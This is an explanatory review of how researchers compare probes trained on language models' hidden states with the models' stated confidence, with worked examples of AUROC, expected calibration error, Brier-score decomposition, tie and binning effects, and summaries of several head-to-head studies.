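# Comparing probes with language models' stated confidence: discrimination, calibration and confounds

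## Probes, stated confidence and the two scores that compare them

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so anyone who relies on them needs to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers do this in two main ways. One is to ask the model how sure it is and record the number or phrase it writes. This is the model's stated confidence, also called verbal or verbalized confidence. The other is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the answer is correct, using the numbers inside the model as it processes the question and answer. In many comparisons the probe does better, and many researchers conclude that models hold information about their own errors that they don't express. Others think much of the difference comes from how researchers measure the two signals.

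### One question through a model

TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions that many of these studies use, includes the question "What is the name of the tool used to sharpen a knife?" Given this question, a language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at the question mark can therefore carry information about the whole question. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used two open Meta models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the vector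 at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose the model answers "a whetstone". A person or program then grades the answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and this grade is the correctness label. TriviaQA's accepted answer is "Steel", with variants such as "Titanic steel", so a program that searches for an accepted string marks the whetstone wrong. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, showed a chatbot's whetstone answer to three human annotators. Two marked it wrong and one marked it correct. Grading errors matter because researchers use the labels both to train the probe and to score the two signals.

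The last step is to ask the model for its confidence. The prompt may request a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "almost certain", and the model produces its reply token by token, as it did the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced this step in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by altering hidden states at chosen positions. Pushing the hidden state at the line break after the answer in a "high confidence" direction raised the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same push at the colon just before the reply worked best at layers 30 to 35. Cutting the colon's access to the question and answer disturbed the reply no more than a control cut did. With a short prompt, cutting its access to the line break changed the first token of the reply in up to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for the control.

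Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model forms a confidence estimate as it finishes the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when prompted to state its confidence. They think this is the main route, but probably not the only one. If they are right, a probe at the line break and the model's stated confidence draw on some of the same internal information.

These studies also use two other measures of confidence for comparison. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Sampling agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

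### How a probe works

The usual probe is a logistic regression on one hidden state:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each entry of h times its weight. The sigmoid function converts w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, and this number, p, is the predicted probability that the answer is correct.

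To train the probe, researchers have the model answer many questions, grade the answers, and save the hidden state at one layer and token for each answer. They then adjust w and b to reduce the average penalty, which is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. The language model does not change. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred labels by chance, so only its performance on questions kept out of training is meaningful. Some studies replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, or pool hidden states over many tokens.

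Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to see what each layer of a neural network contributes. They found that classes became easier to separate with a linear rule in deeper layers.

A probe needs graded answers to train on and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an online service usually withhold. Stated confidence needs neither, so the usual comparison is between a predictor trained on labelled examples and a reply that the model gives without such training.

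A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. Kumaran and colleagues could decode correctness at positions where altering the hidden state had no effect on stated confidence.

### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence signal can be good in two senses, and it can do well in one and badly in the other. Discrimination is how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical scale. Calibration is how closely its values match the share of answers that are correct at each level. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right.

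The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler meaning, which Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out for medical diagnosis. It is the chance that a randomly drawn diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly drawn healthy one. For confidence, correct answers take the place of diseased patients:

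AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of correct answers × number of wrong answers)

A win is a pair in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Here are five invented answers with their stated confidence:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correctness label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
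| C | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| D | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| E | 0.60 | 0 | 0.3600 |

Three correct answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. A scores higher than both B and E. C ties with B and scores higher than E, while D scores lower than B and higher than E. The correct answer scores higher in four pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

For calibration, most studies report the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

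ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those that are correct, and confₘ their mean confidence. With ten bins of equal width, B and C share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.40. A, D and E are each alone in a bin, with gaps of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60. The weighted average of the gaps is 0.33, which is a very poor score, though five answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while other researchers put the same number of answers in each bin, so ECE values from different papers are not always directly comparable.

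The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the label yᵢ:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The five answers score 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from stating 0.5 every time. Answer B, a confident mistake, accounts for two thirds of the total. In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens was slightly better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.75.

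All three scores usually rest on the grade of a single answer. Models normally pick tokens with some randomness, however, and may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish the grade of one answer from the model's expected accuracy on the question, μ, which is the share of correct answers over endlessly many runs. If a predictor gives the question a confidence s before any answer exists, its expected squared error is

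(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The second term is the variance of the grade. If the model gets a question right two times in three, even the ideal forecast, s = 2/3, has an expected squared error of 0.22. Only a predictor that also uses the particular answer can achieve a lower expected error.

### Early work

Mielke and colleagues made one of the first comparisons, using BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot. It answered only 4.8% of their TriviaQA test questions correctly, yet it phrased 29% of its answers confidently, and only 14% of those were right. A classifier trained on the chatbot's hidden states for 50,000 questions predicted correctness with an ECE of 0.018. But BERT, another language model, did about as well from the words alone, which suggests that the difficulty of the question explained much of the classifier's success.

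Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic problems. The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, and the target confidence for each was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. On new questions that each had several correct answers, the trained model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of GPT-3 without this training (lower is better). On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse, scoring 0.155 against 0.104. The study matters for later comparisons because it shows that stated confidence, like a probe, can be trained on labelled data.

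Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied two internal estimates in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). For P(True), they showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "True". For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They built the training data by sampling 30 answers to each question. A question with 20 correct answers appeared 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. On held-out TriviaQA questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 with their largest model.

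P(IK) is closely related to the probe, but Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the new output. They also considered training the model to state a percentage in words, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early experiments. In a footnote, they raised the difficulty problem, noting that the extra output might be learning how hard a question is in general.

The best-known title for the stronger reading is Azaria and Mitchell's "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and trained small neural networks to tell them apart from a model's hidden states. They trained each network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few worked examples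 and asking for "true" or "false" gave about 54%, little better than chance. Most of the statements came from tables of facts, so the experiment mainly tested whether hidden states separate true sentences from false ones, rather than whether a model can recognise its own mistakes. The word "lying" doesn't describe either ability well.

### The dispute

Several papers from 2026 argue that models know about their own errors but fail to report them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the small model Gemma 3 4B, calls poor stated confidence a "readout failure", meaning that the signal exists inside the model but the step that produces words does not pass it on. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from three subject areas, because the best layer's linear probe beat stated confidence in all of them. According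 to *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), stated confidence in the models and task it covers works as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible, while probes can detect that a computation is running on corrupted input. It also warns that a probe that can read such a state will not necessarily predict what the model will do.

The conclusions such findings support depend on the score. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with the stated confidence of a model trained to forecast news events. The probe was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. But the two signals ranked right and wrong forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so the problem with that model's stated confidence was its scale. On GLM-4.5-Air, a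 model from Zhipu AI, the probe also ranked forecasts better, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691, so a difference of scale cannot explain every case.

The sceptical side goes back at least to *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), which compared probes with the token probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to possible answers, rather than with stated confidence. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point to more than twenty. If the models "knew" better than they answered, one would expect many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, but these were common in only one dataset. On the other two, most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure, and the probe gained mainly from better calibration. Liu and colleagues also pointed out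 that the probes had learned from many labelled examples, while the models' direct answers used none. When they trained GPT2-XL on labelled answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) raise further doubts about both probes and stated confidence. In five models of the Qwen2.5 family, different wordings of the confidence question produced scores that barely correlated with one another, so results from a single wording may not generalize. Their probes predicted whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. On most of the factual tests, a simple classifier given only the words of the question matched the probe at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared.

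Both sides accept that hidden states help to predict which answers are right. They disagree about what that information is about, and about whether the model's stated confidence would predict correctness as well under equal conditions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, and it reports a result for each side. Across questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. But they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where difficulty is equal.

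## What AUROC and calibration error can and cannot show

In the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, a probe and a model's stated confidence ranked forecasts about equally well, but one had less than half the ECE of the other. Ranking and calibration can diverge much more than this. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. Source A gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Source B gives the right answers 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.85.

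| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Source B | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.3625 |
| Source A, recalibrated | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Source B, recalibrated | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under A, all 25 pairs tie and each gets half credit, so the AUROC is 12.5 / 25 = 0.5. Under B, the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. A's ECE is 0 because all its answers fall in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5. B's answers fall in two of ten equal-width bins, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 for the right answers and 0.85 for the wrong ones. Each bin holds half the answers, so B's ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.45. Each of A's answers has a squared error of 0.25, so A's Brier score is also 0.25. B's squared errors are 0.0025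 for the right answers and 0.7225 for the wrong ones, which gives a mean of 0.3625.

A wins on ECE and on the Brier score, although it contains no information about which answers are right and B contains all of it. Recalibration brings this out. The simplest method replaces each confidence value with the share of correct answers among those that received it, so B's 0.95 becomes 1 and its 0.85 becomes 0. A's 0.5 stays at 0.5, and no other remapping would help, because A gives all ten answers the same value. (In practice researchers must learn the remapping from one set of labelled answers and test it on another.)

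### Rescaling and AUROC

AUROC depends only on order. If a strictly increasing function is applied to every confidence, the higher value in each pair stays higher and equal values stay equal. The counts of wins and ties do not change, so neither does AUROC. Platt scaling, a common recalibration method, is a function of this kind:

new confidence = sigmoid(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Researchers choose a and b to fit labelled answers, and the function is strictly increasing whenever a is positive.

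AUROC can miss large errors in a model's probabilities, as a medical example shows. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but doctors who followed the new probabilities would advise women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

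The same invariance limits what recalibration can achieve. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Platt scaling cut the ECE of their token probabilities from 0.43 to about 0.05. It did not change the share of questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, while keeping its error rate as low as in English. That share stayed at about 7.5%. For stated confidence, the ECE fell to 0.04 while AUROC stayed near chance.

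AUROC is guaranteed to stay the same only if recalibration applies one strictly increasing function to all answers. Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a step function that can give neighbouring values the same output, and these ties can change AUROC. If researchers fit a separate function to each dataset, the new scores reflect each dataset's base rate, and AUROC over the combined answers can rise even if the ranking within each dataset is no better. In a related result, Ghosh and colleagues found that the correlation between stated confidence and their probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83 when they recalibrated each combination of model and dataset separately. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty.

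AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate as such. When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy matched that in the African languages, the AUROC gap between English and those languages remained. But AUROC does depend on the mix of questions. A wide range of difficulty makes ranking easier, because a source can score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. In English, AUROC was 0.82 over all questions and 0.54 on the hardest tenth.

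In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated ten answers to each of 100,000 questions, with difficulties drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. As an extreme case, one simulated source of confidence gave every answer to a question the same score, the model's true chance of answering that question correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. A probe or a stated confidence can therefore do well on both measures without containing any information about the particular answer. Only comparing several answers to the same question rules this out.

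### Calibration without information

Source A's perfect ECE doesn't depend on the base rate being 0.5. Grimbly describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its ECE is close to zero, but its AUROC is at chance. Weather forecasters have long known this problem. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, though few people would find it very informative.

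A source can therefore have a low ECE either because its high and low confidences both match its accuracy or because its confidences all stay close to the base rate. ECE can't distinguish these cases, but meteorologists do so by splitting the Brier score into parts.

### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy published the standard split in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

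To compute it, group together all answers that received the same confidence. Let Pₖ be the confidence in group k, nₖ the number of answers in it, accₖ the share of those that are correct, N the total number of answers and ȳ the base rate. Then:

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (Pₖ − accₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − ȳ)²
- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The name "reliability" is misleading, because a high value means poor calibration. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses "miscalibration" for this term and "discrimination ability" for resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every source scored on the same answers.

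*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the formula in two steps. Within one group, the mean squared error is (Pₖ − accₖ)² + accₖ(1 − accₖ). Averaged over groups, the first term is reliability and the second is the variance of the grades within groups. By the law of total variance, this within-group variance equals the variance of all the grades, ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is the uncertainty, minus the variance of accuracy between groups, which is the resolution.

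Source A has one group, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.5. Its reliability and resolution are both 0 and its uncertainty is 0.25, so its Brier score is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Source B has two groups of five. Its reliability is ½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.85² = 0.3625. The groups have accuracies of 1 and 0, each 0.5 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.25. Uncertainty is again 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.3625 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.3625.

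Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets reliability as the amount by which the Brier score falls when each confidence is replaced by its group's accuracy, and resolution as the amount by which this recalibrated version beats a constant forecast of the base rate. Recalibration can therefore remove the reliability term but can't add resolution. For B, it lowers the Brier score from 0.3625 to 0, which beats the constant forecast by 0.25.

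Resolution and AUROC both measure discrimination, but they can disagree completely. If a source gives 0.1 to every right answer and 0.9 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 0, the worst possible, but its resolution on the ten answers is 0.25, the best possible. The formula for resolution doesn't contain Pₖ, so separating right answers from wrong ones raises resolution even when the wrong answers get the higher confidences. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes a version of the decomposition that recalibrates with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the confidences, so this source would have a resolution of 0.

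Ghosh and colleagues applied Murphy's decomposition to three recalibrated signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Sampling agreement had the worst ECE, at 0.068, against 0.034 for their probe and 0.033 for stated confidence. But it also had the best Brier score and the highest resolution, at 0.064, against 0.052 for the probe and 0.032 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low ECE largely because its values stayed close to the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration.

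### Proper scores and their limits

The usual argument for the Brier score is that it is strictly proper, which means that the true probabilities have a better expected score than any other forecast. ECE is not strictly proper, because always forecasting the base rate also brings it to zero.

This guarantee covers only comparisons with the true probabilities, so it doesn't settle which of two imperfect sources is better. Bröcker examined the case where one source is strictly more informative, meaning that someone who had only its output could reproduce the statistical behaviour of the other. B is more informative than A in this sense, because anyone can turn B into A by replacing each number with 0.5. If both sources are calibrated, the more informative one can't have the worse expected score. Otherwise, Bröcker shows that either can score better, because the more informative source's poor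 calibration may outweigh the other's lack of resolution. This is why B scores worse than A before recalibration (0.3625 against 0.25).

A model's raw stated confidence may have a worse Brier score than a probe because it contains less information about correctness, or only because it needs rescaling. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by reporting the score's calibration and discrimination terms separately, or by recalibrating both signals on the same labelled answers.

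Brier scores from different datasets are also hard to compare. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists comparing them among common errors, along with believing that a low score shows good calibration. BlenderBot's accuracy on trivia was 4.8%, so a constant confidence of 0.048 would have had a Brier score of 0.046, which is far better than Source A's 0.25 but equally uninformative. A common remedy is the skill score, 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty), which is 0 for any constant forecast of the base rate. Source B's skill score is −0.45 before recalibration and 1 afterwards.

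The base rate may be too weak a reference. Siegert argues for comparing a forecast with the best alternative that would be easily available without it. When he tested forecasts of European summer temperatures, he replaced the long-run average pattern with a forecast based on the previous year, and the resolution of the tested forecasts fell from 0.079 to 0.043 on a score related to the Brier score. For a probe, the corresponding alternative is a predictor given only the question.

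### How ties lower AUROC

Ties make little difference when they are rare. In Hanley and McNeil's worked example, a reader rated 109 CT images in five categories, and about a tenth of the diseased–healthy pairs tied. The AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.911 for a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings.

Stated confidence can be much coarser in practice. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used eight different confidence values across the dataset, and gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies.

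If t is the share of right–wrong pairs that tie, and r the share of the remaining pairs that the source ranks correctly, then

AUROC = r × (1 − t) + t / 2

If a model writes "95%" after 84% of its right answers and 84% of its wrong ones, then about 70% (0.84 × 0.84) of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied at that value. AUROC counts each tie as half, so if the model ranks 90% of the other pairs correctly, its AUROC is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.62. If it ranked all of the other pairs correctly, its AUROC would be 0.65.

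A probe's scores have many decimal places and almost never tie, so part of its lead in AUROC may come from the output format. The 0.62 is a fair score for someone who sees only the printed "95%", because that number doesn't help them choose between two answers that both have it. The 0.62 is weaker evidence about what the model's internal state contains, since the probabilities behind the printed number may still distinguish the tied answers.

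Researchers can test this by keeping the order of the printed values and using a finer score only to break ties. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) did so with models that judge whether an image or video shows something abnormal. Two images with "Yes" probabilities of 0.56 and 0.94 both produce the answer "Yes", so they tie. Averaging over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, gave better results than using the printed answer in all 112 comparisons, with mean gains of 8 to 20 percentage points depending on the benchmark. Tie-breaking alone recovered at least 95% of the average gain on each benchmark. Offering the models a finer scale gave limited help, and on one video benchmark they used an average of 13.5 of the 91 possible ratings.

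*B-CARE* (2026), a study of errors in classifying the stance of a text, found a somewhat smaller effect. Its score had only seven possible values and a lower AUROC than a continuous alternative. Pairs that received the same coarse score accounted for 66.5% to 72.5% of the difference in AUROC, depending on the model.

Breaking ties doesn't always raise AUROC much. When Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each digit of the stated confidence by its token probability, the number of distinct values rose from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630, but average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Extra values improve AUROC only if they help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Song and Lee found a similar result when they raised the numerical precision of one model, which increased its distinct scores from 137 to 65,885 but its AUROC only from 85.26% to 85.27%.

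Ties can also make code compute AUROC incorrectly. If the code sorts the answers and counts them one at a time, tied answers keep whatever order they had in the file. With 70% of pairs tied, the 0.62 above could come out anywhere from 0.27 to 0.97. Giving tied pairs half credit avoids this. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) instead breaks ties at random and averages the results over 200 repetitions. One self-reported confidence in that study took only four values.

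### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With five equal-width bins instead of ten, all of Source B's answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where mean confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.50. Its ECE drops from 0.45 to 0.40 because the slight underconfidence on right answers cancels some of the overconfidence on wrong ones.

Narrow bins can instead make ECE too high, because each bin holds few answers. If a bin holds 20 answers that each have a true 0.8 chance of being right, and the source correctly gives each of them 0.8, the share that turns out right will still typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with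 200 predictions in each sample, and the binned estimate systematically showed a large calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins for estimating calibration error grows with the cube root of the test set's size, and the bound on the estimate's bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times as many answers. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to estimate accuracy at each confidence level, so the result depends on how well that classifier is trained.

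This bias can make stated confidence look better calibrated than a probe. If stated confidence clusters around one value, most answers fall in one large bin, where chance errors average out. A probe that spreads its predictions over the whole scale fills many small bins. Ghosh and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With 15 bins, stated confidence had an ECE 0.013 lower than the probe's, but with 10 bins the difference was 0.001.

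Murphy's terms also need bins when a source rarely repeats a value. Without bins, each of a probe's predictions would form a group of one, with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Resolution would then equal uncertainty, its highest possible value, even for a source that produced random numbers. Binning prevents this, but the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score unless all the confidences in each bin are equal.

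AUROC needs no bins, but it is imprecise in small samples. With Hanley and McNeil's 109 images, the standard error was 0.032. By their method, an AUROC of 0.75 from 50 right and 50 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.05, so a lead of a few hundredths on a test set of that size is weak evidence that one method is better. Precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller class, so thousands of answers with only a dozen mistakes still give a rough estimate.

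### Choosing a score for a use

When reviewers can check only a fixed share of a model's answers and want to start with the least trustworthy, only the order matters, so AUROC is the natural summary and recalibration is irrelevant. But AUROC averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect answers, while the reviewers care about one part of the ranking. An accuracy–rejection curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers after reviewers remove any given share. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' test on film reviews, the remaining answers were 97.9% accurate after the least confident 23.6% were set aside. To reach 98%, a user had to set aside 39.7%, because the model stated no confidence value in between. Joining such widely spaced points with a straight line can distort comparisons between methods. When they replaced the line with steps, sampling agreement fell from first to last among five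 methods.

Other systems act automatically whenever confidence passes a fixed threshold. The right threshold depends on how much is lost when an answer is wrong. If accepting a right answer gains 1 unit and accepting a wrong one loses 4, accepting an answer has a positive expected gain only if its chance of being right is above 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. At that threshold, Source B accepts all ten answers and loses a net 15 units, while Source A accepts none and loses nothing. If accepting a wrong answer loses 9 units, the threshold becomes 0.9, and B accepts only the five right answers and gains 5 units. B's ECE (0.45) and AUROC (1) are the same in both cases. The outcome depends on calibration near the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues recommend measuring this through net benefit, which counts gains and losses in this way. They also recommend reporting AUROC and a calibration plot, which shows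 accuracy at each level of confidence.

Confidence scores shown to users need to be calibrated, because people may take a "90%" beside an answer at face value. They also need resolution, since a source that gave every answer the base rate would not help users decide which answers to trust. Reporting reliability and resolution separately covers both needs, provided the test questions resemble the user's own. Matta, Naphade and Zou point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration depends on the questions used to measure it. If Source A kept giving 0.5 on a harder set where the model got only 30% of answers right, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.2.

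## Head-to-head tests on the same answers

AUROC and ECE both change with the questions, so a fair comparison has to score the probe and the stated confidence on the same answers. *Factual confidence of LLMs*, by Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), compared stated confidence, the probability of the answer's words, P(True) and probes on shared items. Ghosh and colleagues name it as the closest precedent for their own study. Five studies from 2026 made similar comparisons, and in several of them, which method does better depends on the metric.

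### Tied on one score but not the other

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model that answers open questions about the news, such as where Rangers and Club Brugge would play the second leg of a Champions League tie. The prompt usually includes five news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability that it is right. The prompt explains the Brier score and instructs the model to maximise its reward under that rule, which is about as direct as a request for calibrated confidence can be. The test set had 3,020 answers, ten sampled for each of 302 questions. Answers to the same question are not independent, so the results are less precise than they would be with 3,020 independent answers.

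The probe and stated confidence ranked these forecasts about equally well, but the probe had less than half the ECE. AUROC alone would therefore have shown no gain from probing. The claim in the paper's title that forecasters know things they don't say rests on the ECE result. The model's stated confidence was close to its accuracy below 0.5 but too high above 0.5. When it stated 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. Its stated confidence was still informative, with a Brier score of 0.190, compared with about 0.23 for a constant forecast equal to the model's overall accuracy of about 37%.

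The calibration result also depends on how the researchers built the probe. They trained it on roughly 50,000 questions with one graded answer each, which taught it to give calibrated probabilities as well as rank answers correctly. Some other probe designs ranked forecasts well but were overconfident. The researchers also chose the design and layer by comparing options on the same 3,020 answers they used for testing, which tends to make the chosen probe look better than it would on new answers.

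Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Qwen2.5 family, with the signals nearly tied on calibration but clearly different on discrimination. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. The first results gave ECEs of 0.043 for sampling agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence. The gap between best and worst was within sampling error, so the prediction failed by its own criterion. The three figures also came from different sets of questions, because not every signal was usable for every model and dataset.

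The fairer comparison covers the 842 test questions for which all three signals were available. A paper reporting only ECE (here with ten bins) would rank sampling agreement last, but the Brier score reverses the order:

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Improvement on a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 15% |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 25% |
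| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 28% |

The last column compares each Brier score with the 0.202 that comes from always stating the base rate of 28%.

The near-tie in ECE is little evidence of how well calibrated the models' original numbers were, because the comparison used recalibrated scores. The paper refers to "calibrated verbal confidence" and to calibration within each combination of model and dataset, though it does not name the method. Recalibration removes most differences of scale, so a small ECE gap is expected. The raw numbers would probably have looked much worse, since 87% of the replies were 90 or higher when Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Their ECE result therefore doesn't contradict the forecasting result, which compared raw scores.

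Recalibrating each dataset separately also builds its base rate into the scores, which would give even an uninformative signal some resolution. All three signals benefit, so the differences between them remain informative, but the 0.032 for stated confidence may overstate how well it separates right from wrong answers within a dataset.

The probe in this study was also at a disadvantage because its training labels measured consistency rather than correctness. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and trained the probe to predict whether a question would fall in the more or less consistent half. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. It was in effect predicting sampling agreement, so it is unsurprising that sampling agreement itself did better, using about ten times the compute.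 A model can also be consistently wrong, and a probe trained on these labels would learn to classify such answers as safe. The study therefore doesn't show how well a probe trained on correctness would have done on the 842 questions, and it gives no AUROC for predicting correctness.

In mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe ranked answers better than stated confidence did, but that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated after isotonic recalibration. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reinforcement learning method designed to improve its stated confidence along with its answers. They trained the probe on about 4,000 problems and tested it on 145 harder competition problems, with four answers to each. The probe had an AUROC of 0.929, which makes it the better choice for deciding which solutions to check first. The best alternative was the token probability of the whole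 response, at 0.865, so stated confidence can't have scored higher than that. The recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, against 0.143 for the probe, so it was slightly closer to the true success rate.

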